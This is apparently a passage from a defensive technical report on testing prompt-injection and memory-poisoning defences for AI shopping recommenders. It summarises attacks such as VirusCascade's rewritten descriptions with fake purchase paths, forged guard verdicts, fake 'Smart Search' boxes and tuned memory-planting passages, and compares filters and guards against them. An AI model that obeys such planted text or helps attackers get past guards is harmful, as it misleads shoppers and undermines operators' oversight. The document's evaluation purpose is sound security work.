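1. **State what the attacker knows and can edit.** Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's internals, attackers who see its scores, and attackers who see only its output. The seller of T sees rankings and can edit one description, one web page and four reviews. The test should also assume that the seller knows the defence, as does the protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).
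2. **Attack the deployed system.** The search should send each text through the retriever, filters, ranking model and memory, and use T's rank as its score. A harder run can also reveal the filter's verdicts.
3. **Measure on fresh requests.** The search chooses its text on one group of shoppers, and the operator measures exposure on another. Otherwise the result may reflect quirks of a few requests.
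4. **Add human testers.** They should know how the defence works, and some should have experience of writing product copy.
5. **Fix a budget and report results along it.** Exposure after 1, 10, 50 and 200 attempts says more than one figure. A seller can also rehearse on a private copy built from an open model, so limiting edits in the shop doesn't limit the search. The test should count rehearsals separately.
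6. **Report exposure, quality and false positives together.** The protocol also asks for the computing overhead and for how often the system needs the user's approval.
7. **Check the scoring.** Nasr and colleagues found that models used as judges can be fooled, so they verified every successful attack by hand. Software can read T's rank reliably, but a person should confirm that the winning description could pass as a real one.

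Suppose the shop tests a filter this way and gets these results:

| Condition | T's E@3 | HR@3 | Honest texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted, no filter | 0.10 | 0.40 | None |
| Nothing planted, filter on | 0.09 | 0.39 | 3% |
| Fixed attack, no filter | 0.60 | 0.40 | None |
| Fixed attack, filter on | 0.15 | 0.39 | 3% |
| Adaptive attack, 10 attempts, filter on | 0.25 | 0.39 | 3% |
| Adaptive attack, 200 attempts, filter on | 0.45 | 0.39 | 3% |

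On the fixed attack, the filter removes 90% of the seller's gain. After 200 adaptive attempts, it lowers T's exposure only from 0.60 to 0.45, which is 30% of the way to the clean baseline. A stricter filter might lower exposure to 0.20 but flag 15% of honest texts. A report that gave only exposure would omit those false positives and make the stricter filter look clearly better. The precision of the results also depends on the number of shoppers. With 100 shoppers, an E@3 of 0.10 has a margin of error of about ±0.06.

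### Later tests of prompt-injection defences

Adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones, though the size of the gap depends on the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. On the small model Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and adaptive ones 41.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign did best against the fixed attacks, yet adaptive attacks on such defences succeeded up to 50% of the time. That is well below the 71–96% that Nasr and colleagues reached on the same three. Different models and tasks may explain the difference, but so could a weaker search for attacks, so calling a test adaptive gives little indication of how hard it was.

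According to the paper, these failures occur because most defences check each piece of text by itself instead of checking whether the agent's next step serves the user's task, and because the attacks that developers generate for training cover too few strategies.

Some checks outside the model have held up. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations of defences with more than 20,000 attacks, using an attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A recommender has no exact counterpart to this filter, because software can search an answer for a known secret but nothing in an answer that puts T first shows that it is wrong.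 Similar code could still compare a stated battery life with the shop's own measurement.

### A guard trained against an evolving attacker

*WARD*, the guard model for web-browsing agents, is a direct response to these results. A guard reads the same page as the agent, so an attacker can try to manipulate both. WARD's developers therefore trained it in two stages, first on about 177,000 examples and then on pages that also carried text aimed at the guard, such as a forged verdict that the page was harmless. Forged verdicts in both the page's code and its screenshot cut the larger version's recall to 41% on average before the second stage, but its recall was 100% afterwards.

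In the last stage, the attacker and the guard improved in turn:

1. An attacking model, Gemini 3 Flash, gets up to five tries to plant a text on a given page. It remembers what worked and failed there and elsewhere on the same site.
2. A validator discards texts too weak to mislead an agent.
3. The texts that fooled the guard become its next training examples.
4. The updated guard faces the attacker again, for three cycles in all.

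The developers then gave the attacker ten tries on each page from sites that were not in the guard's training data. The share of pages on which at least one attack got through fell from 28.75% to 5.62% for the version with 0.8 billion parameters, and from 21.88% to 3.12% for the one with 2 billion. This test used the same attacking model and loop as the training, which favours the guard.

Results were similar in PIArena, a separate framework in which GPT-5.1 rewrote attacks over several generations for tasks such as answering questions and summarising. Attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against both versions of WARD, compared with 46% for DataSentinel and 92% for PromptGuard. On ordinary web tasks, WARD flagged only 0.20–0.35% of harmless steps. These are strong results for a small model, but a merchant can keep retrying for months, and neither test gave the attacker anything close to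 that.

In one failure especially relevant to recommenders, a user asked an agent to list the title, price and neighbourhood of the first ten used city bikes in Berlin under €200 on a classified-ads site. The attack added a "Smart Search" box to the page with ten invented bikes and the requested details for each. The guard classified the box as harmless. The box matched the task and the site's design, and contained no instruction that the guard could have detected.

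The developers warn that a guard strict enough to catch such boxes would also flag many genuine ones. An assistant can identify genuine boxes by their origin, rather than by their wording or appearance. A shop's own assistant can take search results directly from the shop's database and ignore any list that appears in item text. An independent assistant browsing the site can't access that database, so it would have to repeat the search or open the individual listings.

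### Stronger attackers and the latest models

Many older attack collections are nearly useless for testing newer models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks people wrote for the Gray Swan Arena, a public competition, succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The only adaptive attacker with public code also rarely succeeded, even on the previous generation of models. An operator who tests a defence with existing attacks could therefore think it is strong when the attacks failed because they were old.

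Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker. Teams of AI agents each follow a different strategy, share notes on a whiteboard and see the best texts found so far. Texts that work go into a library for later runs. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker had to make the model call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request.

All the models became markedly less resistant as the attacker became more capable, even those that had looked robust on public benchmarks. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash resisted poorly. The Gemini models ran without the protections that Google adds around them, so a deployed product may resist attacks better.

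The attack goals were deliberately harmless. A model may refuse to send money to a stranger because the request looks dangerous, but still follow a planted instruction that looks innocent. An instruction to favour T also looks innocent, so this test is closer to the attacks a recommender faces than tests built on theft or sabotage are.

Developers' own reports for 2026 show steady improvement:

- Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5. Adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.
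- For the closely related Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan.
- Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is more robust to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6.
- *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for those models, notes a further improvement against instructions planted in outside text.

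If the 0.41% is the success rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, the attacker almost always failed. In either case, the figure measures whether coding agents obeyed the attacker, so such a test would miss the ranking changes that Paeng found.

### VirusCascade

The main test on recommender agents is VirusCascade, which Hao and colleagues published in September 2026. The attacker is a merchant who rewrites one product's description, runs a few fake accounts, and sees only what any customer sees.

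A language model summarises why people buy the category's best-sellers, then rewrites the target's description to mention the same reasons. The attack keeps a version that covers these reasons, stays close to the original and reads naturally. The result contains no commands and little obvious promotion.

The fake accounts, equal in number to 5% of the real users, each interact with up to six products. They start with best-sellers and move through related items to the target, so that the purchases look like a natural change of interest. When the system updates its memories, the purchases appear to be evidence that people who like the best-sellers also like the target. This false association can then spread to real users through the item memories.

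Hao and colleagues first tested how far planted text can spread by putting a few rare phrases into one artificial user's memory in AgentCF, letting that user take part in one round and then removing the user. After five rounds, the phrases had reached the memories of 38% of the real users. Memories that had picked up a phrase still contained one about 80% of the time in each later round, compared with a natural rate of 2%.

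They then ran the full VirusCascade attack on AgentCF and its two variants, with 100 users and 100 candidate products for each. Its mean E@20 was 0.384 across the three systems and two datasets, CDs and films. The best rival attack in each setting averaged 0.199. A random order would give 0.20, so the rival attacks achieved little or nothing. On musical instruments, VirusCascade scored 0.76 to 0.87, although DrunkAgent also did well, at 0.56 to 0.59.

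Neither part of the attack was enough by itself. For AgentCF on CDs, E@20 was 0.374 with both parts, 0.131 without the planned purchase paths and 0.071 without the new description. In all six settings, removing either part left E@20 at 0.23 or less. So a shop that can't recognise the descriptions may still stop the attack by making fake purchases expensive or keeping unverified purchases out of item memory.

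The usual signs of manipulation were weak. On CDs, the altered descriptions had a perplexity of 32.2, while the originals averaged 28.8 and ranged from 10 to 90. Human readers flagged 21.9% of the altered descriptions as manipulated and 19.3% of the originals, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Overall recommendation quality also changed little. For AgentCF on CDs, HR@20 fell from 0.260 to 0.250.

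The attack was considerably weaker when there were more real users. When their number rose from 100 to 500 and the number of fake accounts stayed at five, the average E@20 fell to 0.124, below the rate for a random order. An attacker would need many more fake accounts in a large shop to match the headline result. The effect also faded over 20 rounds of ordinary use, though it did not disappear.

### Four defences against VirusCascade

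In an appendix, Hao and colleagues tested four defences on the CD data. ONION removes odd words, TrustRAG filters retrieved texts, and A-MemGuard compares the conclusions that related memories lead to. Fraudar looks for groups of accounts with unusually dense links to the same products.

| E@20 under VirusCascade | AgentCF | Sequential variant | Retrieval variant | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.374 | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.461 |
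| Fraudar | 0.303 | 0.424 | 0.232 | 0.320 |
| A-MemGuard | 0.202 | 0.242 | 0.232 | 0.225 |
| ONION | 0.256 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.220 |
| TrustRAG | 0.151 | 0.152 | 0.111 | 0.138 |

TrustRAG reduced exposure most and Fraudar least. Fraudar's weak result fits the attack, which sends the fake accounts along different paths so that they don't form an obvious block. ONION did better than expected given the near-normal perplexity.

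The attack was not tuned to any of the four defences, so the table shows how they handle a fixed attack. VirusCascade checks its descriptions for natural wording, which overlaps with what ONION measures, but it did not use the defences' output or revise texts that failed. A tuned attack would probably do better, as Qian's attackers did after adapting to CognitiveGuard.

It is also hard to say how much of the fall in the target's exposure the defences caused, because some of it may come from a different ranking process. Hao and colleagues advise against comparing across defences because each one changes how the system ranks items. Even with no attack, the systems with A-MemGuard put the user's hidden item in the top 20 for 38–45% of users, compared with 25–27% for the undefended ones.

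The paper gives no clean E@20 for the target items, so readers can't tell which defence came closest to restoring the honest ranking. TrustRAG still left the target with almost three times its fair exposure if the clean figure was 0.05, but if it was 0.20, TrustRAG pushed the target below its honest position, which a rival could exploit. The paper also reports ranking quality but no false-positive rates. A fuller test would add both missing measures and let the attacker rewrite the description after seeing the target's rank under each defence.

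### Attacks tuned to a memory system

*MemoryDojo* shows what such tuning can achieve against memory by counting how many later tasks were affected by a passage planted in one tool result. In the travel tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel.

The optimiser, GPT-5.6 Sol, received a description of the memory software and revised the passage based on how well it worked on separate tasks with different tools. A seller might similarly test an attack on a private copy of a shop's assistant. The table shows the results for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

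| Memory system | Success in the same session: original text | Success in the same session: tuned text | Later tasks affected: original text | Later tasks affected: tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25% | 19% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 23% | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 24% | 26% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 21% | 10% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 23% | 25% | 20% | 30% |

On Mem0, tuning the attack text halved its immediate success but more than doubled its effect on later tasks. A test that ended after the first session would have made the tuned text look weaker, even though it was more dangerous. Agentic recommenders should therefore be tested over several sessions.

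Tuning the passage improved the attack in different ways on Mem0 and Letta. On Mem0, the tuned passage entered memory more often. On Letta, the agent retrieved it only slightly more often, but the share of those retrievals that changed the agent's behaviour rose from 24% to 64%. A filter on what enters memory would have had little chance of detecting the difference on Letta.

The tuned texts also worked on models they had not been tuned on, though unevenly. On GPT-5.4-mini, they affected 49% of later tasks with Memora and 0.3% with Graphiti.

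An established memory gave considerable protection. In another test, the researchers filled each memory with about 48 ordinary conversations and mixed all four kinds of task. The passage then affected no later tasks on Letta and at most 5.3% on the other systems, though with Memora it still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs. A shop should run separate tests for new and long-standing customers, since an average over both could hide a serious weakness among the new ones. *MemoryDojo* compares memory software and leaves defences to future work, so nobody has yet shown how far the write rules and labels described earlier would lower these figures.

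### When two filters miss the same text

An operator might hope to make up for imperfect defences by using several. If one filter misses 10% of planted texts and another also misses 10%, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The last term is 10% only if the filters' errors are independent. If they miss exactly the same texts, it is 100%, and the second filter adds nothing. When both miss a share m of the texts and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

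m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

If two defences each miss m = 10% of planted texts and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of planted texts get past both, compared with 1% if the errors are independent.

Filters tend to fail together because some texts are hard for all of them. Suppose that 80 of 100 planted reviews are easy to detect and 20 are hard. Two filters each catch every easy review and miss half of the hard ones, so each misses 10% overall. Even if each filter's misses among the hard reviews are random and independent of the other's, about five of the 20 get past both, or 5% of the total.

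An adaptive seller makes this worse by writing only plain reviews. Each filter then misses half of them, and a quarter get past both. A seller who can retry will concentrate on that quarter. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined, and concluded that adding more doesn't solve the problem.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining signals that work in different ways, especially ones that an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. Two classifiers that both judge text by its wording will probably miss the same plainly written claim that T runs for 40 hours. The shop's own measurement of 20 hours contradicts the claim however the seller phrases it. The age of the reviewers' accounts is another useful signal, because rewording a review doesn't change it.

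The operator can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same planted texts and counting those that pass both, then running the search against both filters at once. The same test should count honest texts that either filter flags. If each filter wrongly flags 3% of honest texts and these errors are independent, together they flag 5.9%. In the earbud request, that is about 12 of the 205 honest texts, compared with six for one filter.
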